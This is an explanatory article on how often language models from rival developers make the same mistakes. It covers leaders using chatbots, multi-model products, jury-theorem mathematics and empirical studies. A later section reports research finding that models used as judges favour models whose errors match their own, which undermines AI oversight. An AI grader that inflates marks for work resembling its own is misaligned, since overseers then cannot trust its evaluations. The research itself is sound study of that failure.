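# Correlated errors and shared biases across language models from different developers

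## Why do decision-makers consult more than one AI model?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on language models built by rival companies, yet these models often make the same mistakes and often lean the same way on questions of politics and judgement. Two models have correlated errors when they get the same questions wrong more often than would happen by chance, given their separate error rates. The stronger the correlation, the less a person learns by asking a second model. This matters more now that heads of government consult chatbots.

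### Leaders who ask chatbots

On 3 August 2025 (Thanh Danh, *AI in government?*, 2025), the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he used ChatGPT, from the American developer OpenAI, and Le Chat, from the French developer Mistral. He said he used them "quite often", "if for nothing else than for a second opinion", asking such questions as "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" Critics answered that Swedes had elected Kristersson and not ChatGPT. *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* (Min) also reports experts' worries that answers might be inaccurate and that state information might reach American servers. Kristersson's press secretary replied that nothing security-sensitive went in and that the tools served "more as a sounding board".

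Kristersson named two services, but the published quotations do not show that he asked both the same question. He may have wanted a "second opinion" on his own staff's advice rather than on another model's answer.

Two cases from October 2026 each centre on a single chatbot. In the United States, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) relays the account of an official who attended a December 2025 Oval Office meeting between President Donald Trump and Elon Musk. According to the official, Trump spent hours asking Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, about his presidency and legacy. Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump about it on 28 October. Their letter (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026) cites press reports that Trump asked how Venezuelans would respond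 to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly described Maduro as a "deeply unpopular dictator" whose fall many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. US forces seized Maduro a few weeks later.

Opposition lawmakers wrote the letter days before an election, and the link between Grok's answer and the operation is conjecture. AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. The lawmakers asked the White House to keep every official exchange with Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and an official told Politico that the administration preserves all the records the law requires. Han's *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026) recounts that Trump told reporters in September, "I use AI. Yes, I do," and then declined to say how.

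By contrast, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published his chatbot's answer. Lee had brought the heads of two new bodies, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service, into Cabinet meetings. By custom, the chiefs of investigative agencies stay away because they may have to investigate the government. On 21 October, Lee posted a reply from Google's Gemini on X that supported his decision, under the heading "I asked Gemini". *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that opposition politicians then put their own questions to Gemini and got answers that supported their position. One lawmaker, Na Kyung-won, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (观察者网, 2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, adds that the newspaper also asked Gemini whether the practice was right.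 Gemini replied that such attendance was uncommon and that the agency heads were not, in principle, among those who attend.

So one model gave politicians on both sides something to quote. The two answers do not directly contradict each other, because Lee's reply dealt with the president's legal authority over the agencies, while the newspaper's dealt with custom and the rules of the meeting. Anyone who read only one of them would have seen only half of the dispute.

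Joanna Bryson, a researcher on AI and its governance, published her replies to a Korean journalist in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026). She wrote that she does not use chatbots much, but when an answer is hard to get she tries "several independent models, preferably from different countries and knowledgebases", just as she would take a hard problem to people from several academic backgrounds. This approach is sensible if the models are independent.

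### Products that put one question to several models

Several companies now sell the ability to consult more than one model as a feature. Researcher, the research tool in Microsoft's 365 office software, has a mode called Model Council that sends the same question simultaneously to agents running on OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. It keeps each agent's full report and adds a summary of "where the models agree, where they diverge, and what each uniquely contributes". Only customers in Microsoft's early-access programme can use it.

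Perplexity, an AI search company, has a feature, also called Model Council, that goes further by merging the answers. It runs a query on three models, and CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* gives Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 as an example. A separate synthesiser model then combines the replies into one answer, resolving conflicts where it can and marking where the models still differ. The launch text on Product Hunt's *Model Council in Perplexity* promises "a higher-confidence answer", and a commenter there recommends treating the models as "distinct individuals with different tastes and perspectives".

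OneAnswerAI is a mobile app that queries models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers*, Foroudian writes that it reduces hallucinations (fluent statements that are false) by "only accepting information supported by consensus", and recommends it to top executives "assessing strategy or risk where accuracy matters". The write-up is promotional and does not report how often the three models are wrong together, which an executive would need to know. The free version uses only Gemini.

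Microsoft's design gives the reader two full reports to compare. The products that merge answers compare them automatically, so their customers rely on agreement as a sign of truth, whether or not they look at the separate answers.

### What a language model is, and why two might differ

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, often hundreds of billions. Given some text, it uses these numbers to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

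Training sets the model's numbers in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, such as web pages, books and computer code. At each position, the training software checks what probability the model gave to the token that came next. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 50% gives a penalty of about 0.7, and 1% gives about 4.6. The software then adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and does this over trillions of tokens. The model learns a great deal about the world this way, because facts help with prediction. But the penalty measures how well the model predicts what people wrote, so if most writers repeat a mistake, a model that repeats it too scores well.

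A model that has only been pretrained is hard to use as an adviser because it may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training teaches it to answer. Developers show the model examples of good replies, have people or other AI systems rate its attempts, and set it graded tasks such as mathematics problems with known solutions, adjusting its parameters to make good responses more likely. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from this stage, including how cautious it is, what it declines to do, and how it handles contested political questions.

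There are decent reasons to expect models from different developers to differ. Each developer chooses and filters its own text, designs its own model, hires its own raters and writes the rules they follow. Developers also place standing instructions ahead of a user's question, and can change them overnight. Grok shows how far one developer can change its model. Raskin and Garcia recall in their letter that Musk had Grok altered to stop it giving "politically correct" responses, and that in July 2025 it produced text praising Adolf Hitler. There was no reason to expect other developers' models to share a fault that came from a change at Musk's company.

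However, developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods, so models from separate companies may not give independent opinions. Kristersson's use of an American service and a French one fits Bryson's advice about different countries, but the two models may still have learned from the same material.

### What a second opinion can do

Suppose a minister asks a chatbot when a treaty entered into force and gets the wrong year. The mistake may be a random slip. Chatbots usually pick their words partly by chance, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Han cites two researchers, Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, as saying that chatbots can respond differently to identical questions. A second opinion is good at catching such slips, but the minister can usually get one by asking the same model again instead of consulting another developer's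 model.

A systematic error is more persistent. If the model has learned the wrong year, it will give that year nearly every time, with the same fluency, and asking again will only make the minister surer of it. Another developer's model can help if it did not learn the same wrong year. The case for consulting several developers on matters of fact therefore depends almost entirely on their models not sharing the same errors.

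Some questions, such as Kristersson's "should we think the complete opposite?", have no agreed right answer, so a second model cannot correct the first. But it can show that the first answer involved a judgement, by weighing the same considerations differently or raising one that the first left out. A prime minister who gets two different recommendations at least learns that there is a choice to make, which two matching recommendations can hide.

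This is why it helps to distinguish errors from slants. An error is a claim that the facts contradict. A slant is a consistent lean in one direction on questions of value, politics or judgement, where there may be no agreed right answer. One reply can mix fact with judgement. Lee's office defended his post by saying that he "only checked facts on laws", and one can indeed check whether the Government Organization Act places the two agencies under the president. But *국정현안 'AI답변' 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적* (이, 2026) reports that the reply Lee posted also called the case against attendance "sophistry", which is a judgement about an argument and can't be confirmed by reading the law.

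Slants are harder to spot because every sentence in a slanted answer can be true. Grok's reported reply on Venezuela is an example. Many Venezuelans may well have disliked Maduro, and Raskin and Garcia themselves write that Venezuelan exiles in the United States celebrated his arrest. An adviser could be right about the celebrations and still mislead a president by leaving out the legal objections, the risk to soldiers or the question of who would govern next. Checking the facts would not expose the omission, but a second model might if it did not leave out the same things.

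### Agreement and independence

People tend to treat agreement between advisers as evidence that the advisers are right. Agreement is weaker evidence if the advisers would also have agreed when wrong.

Two advisers have independent errors if, given the true answer, one adviser's being wrong tells you nothing about whether the other is wrong. The definition takes the true answer as given because good advisers often agree simply by being right. Two good doctors who examine the same broken leg will both report a fracture because the leg is broken. But if both trained on the same faulty textbook and one misses a hairline crack, the other is more likely to miss it too, so their agreement that the bone is sound is weaker evidence than it seems. False agreement occurs when two advisers accept the same false claim, so that neither objects to it.

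A high rate of agreement does not by itself show whether a second model is worth consulting, because two excellent independent models agree nearly all the time, and so do two copies of one mediocre model. The more often two models make the same errors, the fewer mistakes a user can catch by comparing their answers. An app that accepts only statements its models agree on will let through a falsehood they share, and it may reject a correct statement that only one of them made.

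Disagreement between answers needs to be interpreted as carefully as agreement. The Korean politicians got conflicting answers from a single model by asking it different questions. If Lee had sent his question to models from three developers, their answers might have matched partly because all three received the same wording.

### Why power raises the stakes

Some advice is easy to test, such as how long to boil an egg, but a president who asks how a foreign population will react to the capture of its leader learns whether the answer was right only after the decision can't be undone. An expert can examine an adviser's reasoning. A leader outside their own field often can't, and must judge the advice mostly by how confident the advisers sound and whether they agree. The people who rely most on agreement are therefore also the least able to tell when it isn't evidence that the advice is right.

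Leaders can also use an AI's answer to defend their decisions in public. Lee published Gemini's reply to rebut his critics. 이 reports the objection that a private company's AI was standing in for a formal legal review or an official interpretation of the law. Matching replies from three companies' models would look even more impressive, and officials might find it harder to press their doubts. Bryson told the Korean journalist that the more important a person's decisions are, the more that person needs to be "immersed in a network that holds that power to account". A panel of chatbots does not provide such a network, even if the models are varied.

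In their letter, Raskin and Garcia also point to a case in which people did catch the error. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the military began planning a response. Mehta (2026) writes in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* that officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation. The report's author had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. A second chatbot would have helped only if it had not made the same mistake.

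## How much does a second opinion add when advisers share errors?

In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein describes someone who tries to check their memory of a timetable by consulting a mental picture of the page. He compares this mistake to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it printed is true. *Hauptli’s Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein’s Philosophical Investigations* quotes his objection that "justification consists in appealing to something independent". The mental picture isn't independent, because it comes from the same memory that is in doubt.

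A second copy of a newspaper is useless for checking the first because both contain the same text. A different newspaper might help, unless both printed the same agency report. Most pairs of advisers fall somewhere between two copies of one newspaper and two reporters working independently, and basic probability is enough to calculate how much a second opinion adds in each case.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

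In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for asking more people. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every member has the same chance of being right, that chance is better than half, and whether one member is right has no bearing on whether another is. Then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

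If three advisers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in another 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such advisers, that figure rises to 98.0%, because the majority is less likely to be wrong when there are more independent votes.

Jurors' votes are not independent just because the jurors vote in secret and do not influence each other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, the jurors have heard the same witnesses, they think in the same language and concepts, and they may all be sitting in the same hot room. These shared influences tend to make them err together, like the two doctors trained on one faulty textbook.

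### How often two advisers are wrong together

If an adviser scores 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its average score over many questions is its error rate, p₁ for the first adviser and p₂ for the second. The product of their scores on a question is 1 only when both are wrong, so the average product is the rate at which they fail together.

If the errors are independent, that rate is p₁p₂. Any excess over p₁p₂ is the covariance of the two scores. The error correlation, r, is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which measure how much each score varies. A score that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

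**both wrong = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to calculate false agreement between language models that judge whether claims are true. The paper applies it only to false claims, where an error means accepting the claim. On yes/no questions, the formula covers all false agreement, because two advisers who are both wrong must give the same answer.

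Suppose each adviser is wrong 20% of the time, whether the right answer is yes or no, and that yes and no are each right half the time. The first term of the formula is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The square root is 0.16, so a correlation of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

| Error correlation (r) | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
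| 0 | 64% | 4% | 32% | 94.1% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 16% | 85.7% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

A minister who asks one of these advisers can be 80% confident in the answer. If a second adviser with independent errors agrees, that confidence rises to 94.1%, because the two are right in 64 of every 68 cases in which they agree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, agreement raises it only to 85.7%. At a correlation of 1, it stays at 80%, because the second adviser always gives the same answer as the first.

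An independent second adviser disagrees with 80% of the first one's wrong answers, while one whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's disagrees with only 40% of them. The correlated pair also agree more often, on 84% of questions instead of 68%, so they would look like the better pair to the minister.

With more than two possible answers, advisers can both be wrong and still disagree. Suppose the same two advisers answer questions with four options. If their errors are independent and each picks at random among the three wrong options, they choose the same wrong one on only 1.3% of questions, and when they agree, they are right 98.0% of the time. At r = 0.5, both are wrong on 12% of questions. If they still choose at random among the wrong options, they are right 94.7% of the time when they agree. If they instead choose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both are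 wrong, they are right 90.9% of the time when they agree.

The value of a second opinion depends on whether advisers fail on the same questions and whether they then give the same wrong answer, especially on open questions such as the year a treaty entered into force. Dozens of wrong years are plausible, so two independent advisers will seldom give the same one. If two advisers do give the same wrong year, they probably got it from a common source.

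### The limits of false agreement

Two advisers can't both be wrong more often than the better one is, so the smaller of their error rates is the upper limit on false agreement. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of error rates of 10% and 5%. Both advisers would be wrong on 0.5% of claims if their errors were independent, and on 5%, ten times as many, if their errors overlapped as much as possible, with no change in either adviser's accuracy.

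In that example the correlation cannot exceed about 0.69, because the weaker adviser, who is wrong 10% of the time, must make some errors that the stronger one does not. At that maximum, the weaker adviser repeats every mistake the stronger one makes and so exposes none of them, although a correlation of 0.69 might suggest some independence.

The formula also implies that a second adviser who thinks differently but is wrong more often may be no better at preventing false agreement. Suppose the first adviser is still wrong 20% of the time, and the minister replaces the second with one who has an error correlation of only 0.2 but is wrong 40% of the time. The two advisers now give the same wrong answer on 11.9% of questions, almost exactly as before. When they agree, they are right only 81.3% of the time, hardly better than the first adviser alone. They disagree on 36% of questions, usually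 because the new adviser is wrong.

All these calculations require knowing the right answers, which a person seeking advice doesn't have. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this problem by putting a claim and its opposite to each model separately, for example that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both do this must share an error. In an illustration with 100 such pairs, two models share an error on 10, and 6 of these show up as contradictions. The check misses the other 4 because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one doesn't contradict itself. The check therefore gives only a minimum for false agreement, which can be low for models that rarely contradict themselves even if they share many errors.

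### What a larger panel is worth

Survey statisticians faced the problem of correlated sources long before people could consult several chatbots. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so a researcher learns less from interviewing twenty women in one village than from interviewing twenty in different villages. Kish (1975) calculates this loss of information in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, using the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a sum.

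Take k measurements with equal variances and an average correlation of r. Their sum has k + k(k − 1)r times the variance of a single measurement. Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average, which is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times that of one measurement. An average of m independent measurements would have 1/m times the variance. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

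**effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)**

At a correlation of 0.5, two advisers are worth 1.33 independent ones, three are worth 1.5 and nine are worth 1.8. As the number of advisers grows, the result approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so no number of these advisers would be worth more than two independent ones. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) likewise concluded that a set of dependent sources of numerical estimates is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

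*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer chosen by most of 100 human readers counted as correct. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right in 99.99% of the cases where they all agreed.

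Kish's formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to majority votes. A correlation describes a pair of advisers, while the outcome of a vote among three also depends on how often all three err together. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet’s Jury Theorem*, considers three jurors who are each right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between each pair. Their majority would be right 84.4% of the time if they were independent, but with the correlation it could be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time. In the best case, jurors err either alone, so that the other two outvote them, or all together. In the worst case, shared mistakes always involve exactly two jurors, who outvote the third.

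For three advisers who are each right 80% of the time, with r = 0.5 between each pair, the same calculation puts the majority's accuracy between 72% and 88%. So a majority of three can be less accurate than any one of its members, and the accuracies and pairwise correlations alone aren't enough to rule this out.

### When everyone relies on the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, explain the correlation more realistically. Condorcet's theorem assumes that each vote depends on the truth independently of the other votes. In a real trial, jurors see only the evidence presented in court, which is usually a good guide but would sometimes mislead even an ideal observer. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. If you know that a defendant is guilty and that ten jurors have voted to acquit,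 you would expect the eleventh to acquit too, because the evidence is probably misleading.

When advisers share the same evidence, voting can correct their separate misreadings of it but not flaws in the evidence itself. However many advisers vote, the majority cannot be right more often than the evidence is sound. Suppose the shared evidence is misleading on 13.6% of questions, and each adviser misreads it 8.8% of the time. (An adviser who misreads misleading evidence gets the right answer by luck.) Each adviser is then wrong 20% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example. A majority of three is right 84.8% of the time, compared with 89.6% if their errors were independent, and no panel of any size can exceed 86.4%.

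On questions where the evidence misleads, adding advisers makes a majority vote less accurate. If each adviser has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time. When every adviser is wrong, choosing among their answers cannot produce a right one, so no such method can have an error rate below the rate at which all the advisers are wrong together.

*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proved that even when voters' errors are correlated, a suitable voting rule converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as their number grows. This could be true of an electorate in which most people never influence each other. The result is of little help to someone consulting three or five models, because it depends on the group being very large.

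### Noise and shared bias

Advisers' numerical estimates can be wrong because of noise, which differs between advisers, and because of a bias they share. Averaging the estimates removes much of the noise but none of the shared bias.

Suppose a railway will cost 10 billion euros, and a minister asks several advisers for an estimate. They all tend to guess 2 billion too low, and each is also off by their own random amount, with a standard deviation of 3 billion. The typical error of an average of k estimates, in billions, is the square root of 2² + 3²/k. This is 3.6 billion for one adviser, 2.2 billion for nine, and still 2.0 billion for a thousand. The average of a thousand estimates would almost always be very close to 8 billion, so a minister who judged its accuracy by how closely repeated averages matched would be very confident in an estimate that was about 2 billion too low.

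This kind of bias does not show up in the error correlation, which measures how errors vary together around their own averages. An error of 2 billion in every estimate does not vary, so the advisers' correlation would be 0 and Kish's formula would give nine votes for nine advisers. A shared error that changes from question to question does show up. The variance of the average, as a share of one adviser's variance, is then r + (1 − r)/k. Adding advisers shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves r in place, which is why the ceiling is 1/r.

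A shared slant works much like the railway advisers' bias. If every model on a panel leans towards caution in foreign policy, a summary of their advice will too, however each model words it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jury theorems apply only where a decision can be correct or incorrect, so they can't settle how many models Kristersson should consult on whether Sweden ought to do "the complete opposite".

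### Does dependent agreement count as evidence?

Philosophers have argued over whether an opinion adds anything when it depends entirely on another. In 2010 Adam Elga called it "completely uncontroversial" that an extra opinion should sway people only to the extent that they think it is independent of the opinions they have already counted. Thomas Kelly, who disagrees with Elga about much else, wrote the same year that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". In 2013 Jennifer Lackey rejected this principle.

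Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates the dispute with a story about cheating in a logic exam. You see that Anna has one answer while Beth and Chad have the other, but you also saw Chad copy from Beth. It seems obvious that you should ignore Chad's answer, which leaves one opinion on each side.

Lackey replies that the value of Chad's agreement depends on how he copied. It is some evidence that Beth is right if Chad first looked over her working, or at least considered whether she was good at logic, but it is worthless if he would have copied anything, however absurd. Lackey attributes the second case to Chad's irrationality, which means he was never Beth's equal as a thinker, and sees no need for a special principle about dependence.

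Barnett answers with a case in which nobody copies and nobody is irrational. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that no one ever misapplies. One woman, Dawn, uses the chicken's head movements, which are equally reliable. Dawn judges that a certain chicken is female, and the millions all judge that it is male. An onlooker should think male and female equally likely. The millions were bound to agree with each other whether or not their method worked on this chicken, so their judgments count as one even if they have never met. Lackey's diagnosis can't explain this, so some principle about dependence seems necessary.

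Barnett proposes that one opinion is completely dependent on another if knowing the second would have let you predict the first with certainty. This also fits Lackey's examples. Suppose Beth answers 80% of exam questions correctly, and Chad, checking Beth's working, catches half of the mistakes and never spoils a right answer. You could not have been certain that they would agree, and when they do, they are right 88.9% of the time. If Chad checked only Beth's general reliability, you learn from the copied answer that Beth passed the check, but once you know that, the copying adds nothing.

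Lackey went further and denied that the weight of an opinion tracks how independent it is. Another of Barnett's cases lends this some support. Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, when he writes the opposite. Nobody can predict Chad's answer with certainty, and he is right more often than not. Yet agreement between them is worthless as evidence, because it depends only on the die. If Beth is right 80% of the time, their error correlation is 0.58. If Chad also writes the opposite on a five, the correlation falls to 0.27, but their agreement is still worthless. In the earlier example, agreement between two equally accurate advisers with a correlation of 0.5 carried some weight, so a lower correlation does not always mean a more useful second opinion.

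A second adviser's agreement adds support only if that adviser is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. In the die example, Chad agrees equally often in both cases. If two advisers are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second agrees 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% when the first is wrong. Before the second adviser answers, the odds that the first is right are 4 to 1. Agreement multiplies those odds by 90/60, raising them to 6 to 1, or 85.7%. If the advisers are independent, the second agrees 80% of the time when the first is right and 20% when the first is wrong, so agreement raises the odds to 16 to 1.

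Agreement can be even stronger evidence than it would be between independent advisers if the two tend to err on different questions. Barnett describes two students with complementary skills, who almost never make mistakes in the same area. In the extreme case, if two advisers were each wrong 20% of the time but never on the same question, they would disagree 40% of the time and be right whenever they agreed.

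## How often do models from different developers make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the responses of more than 350 language models to measure how often they give the same wrong answer.

### Matching wrong answers

Two of the three datasets Kim and colleagues used come from public leaderboards, which rank models by their answers to the same multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models anyone can download, has answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford University's Helm has answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each, on subjects including jurisprudence, astronomy and US foreign policy. Those models come from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. For the third dataset, Kim and colleagues had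 20 models from five companies score how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, 1,800 pairs in all. The researchers scored 450 of the pairs themselves for comparison.

Accurate models often agree because they are both right, so Kim and colleagues counted agreement only on questions that both models got wrong. Models that picked at random among the wrong options would match on a third of these questions on Helm and 12.7% on Hugging Face. The average pair matched on 60% on Helm and 42.3% on Hugging Face. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance.

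Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, though, because exam writers try to include a wrong option that tempts people who half know the subject. Two models might both choose that option without being alike in any other way.

The résumé scores have no wrong options to match, so the researchers subtracted their own score from each model's and measured how strongly these differences were correlated between models. The correlation was about 0.65 for a typical pair from different companies. But fitness for a job is a matter of judgement, and any mistake in the researchers' scores would make all the models look wrong in the same direction.

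The 60% on Helm covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it leaves out those on which one model's correct answer would have exposed the other's mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes these questions by dividing the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. Kim and colleagues report a similar measure in their appendix. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, it is about 24% on both leaderboards. Comparing the two models' answers would therefore have revealed a conflict on roughly three-quarters of the questions that at least one got wrong, though the person asking would still have had to work out which answer, if either, was right.

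### What makes two models err alike

Kim and colleagues also ran a regression, which estimates how much each feature of a pair adds to the match rate while holding the other features constant. On Hugging Face, two models from the same company match 6.6 percentage points more often when both are wrong, and two with the same base architecture match 7.6 points more often. On Helm, a shared company adds only 2.2 points, and accuracy matters far more. For Helm models from different companies, the regression implies these rates:

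| Accuracy of both models | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | Same wrong answer, when at least one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 52% | 23% |
| Average | 60% | 24% |
| One standard deviation above average | 74% | 32% |

When both models are wrong, two of the more accurate models from rival companies are more likely to give the same wrong answer than two average models from the same company, which match 62% of the time. Accuracy has a smaller effect on Hugging Face, where the match rate rises from 40% for two models of average accuracy to 45% for two models one standard deviation above average.

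On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the American company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They were both wrong on about 22% of the exam, or some 3,100 questions, so their wrong answers differed on only about four. Even two closely related Llama models from Meta matched less often, at 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the Google and Writer models, but it is hard to explain such a match unless they share a base model or one learned from the other. Anyone who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing, and could not have known this from the product names.

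To see how shared errors might affect people, Kim and colleagues simulated a hiring market in which every firm ranks the same applicants and interviews its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none. When the 20 firms used different models, about a fifth of applicants got none. Some of these rejections may have been correct, since a résumé can be a poor fit for the job at every firm.

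In another version of the simulation, each firm could hire only one person. When firms used the newest model from each of the five companies, they were best at hiring the applicants whom the researchers had rated highly. These models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy mattered more.

Shared errors also make grading less reliable when one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to grade the others, counting an answer as right if it matched the grader's own. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as right whenever they had given the same wrong answer.

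### Separating similarity from accuracy

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that nine models, when judging written answers without an answer key, gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, a large Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of those from Meta's larger Llama model. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The pattern held for models outside the judge's own family, and after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the models being judged.

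Showing this required a measure of similarity that would not rise simply because two models were both right. The paper's measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, takes three steps to calculate.

The first step is to calculate the observed agreement. This is the chance that two models would match on a question if each drew its answer according to its own probabilities, averaged over all the questions. For each question, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. If one model gives four options 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%, and the other gives them 60%, 30%, 5% and 5%, the chance of a match is 0.42 + 0.06 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.485.

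Next comes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer, which are close to their accuracies if the models are neither overconfident nor underconfident. If the models are independent and spread their wrong answers evenly over the n − 1 wrong options, then:

**expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)**

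Finally, the measure compares the agreement beyond this level with the most there could be:

**similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)**

A result of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. A negative result means they agree less often, and the maximum is 1.

The earlier pair of advisers were each right 80% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.5. They were both right on 72% of questions and both wrong on 12%. If the questions have four options and each adviser is certain of every answer, their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, as on Helm, they give the same wrong answer on 7.2% of questions and agree on 79.2% overall. Their similarity is then (0.792 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.40. If they instead pick at random among the wrong options, their similarity falls to 0.31, but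 their error correlation is still 0.5 because it depends only on whether each adviser was wrong.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard, using two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average similarity to other developers' models in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend held within individual subjects and was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

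Both teams used Hugging Face's leaderboard, so this result is not a fully independent confirmation of Kim and colleagues' finding. The results on Helm and the résumés are separate evidence. The trend comes from comparing strong models with weak ones rather than from following developers' models over time. It covers only multiple-choice questions answered by models older than those behind today's chatbots.

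Models can become more similar and still share fewer wrong answers if they also become more accurate. Two models that are each right 95% of the time can share a wrong answer on at most 5% of questions, less than the 7.2% in the example above. A person who consults better models will see fewer errors, but a second model is less likely to expose the ones that remain.

### Newer models on law and science

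More recent models still share mistakes on specialist exams. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

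That looks much worse than the 60% on Helm, which also has four options per question, but the two figures may not be comparable. Kim and colleagues compared answers between pairs of models. If Manrique and colleagues counted the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, their method would give a higher figure for the same answers. Suppose ten models miss a question, eight choose the same wrong option, and the other two each choose a different one. Then 80% of the failing models chose the most popular wrong option, but only 62% of the pairs match.

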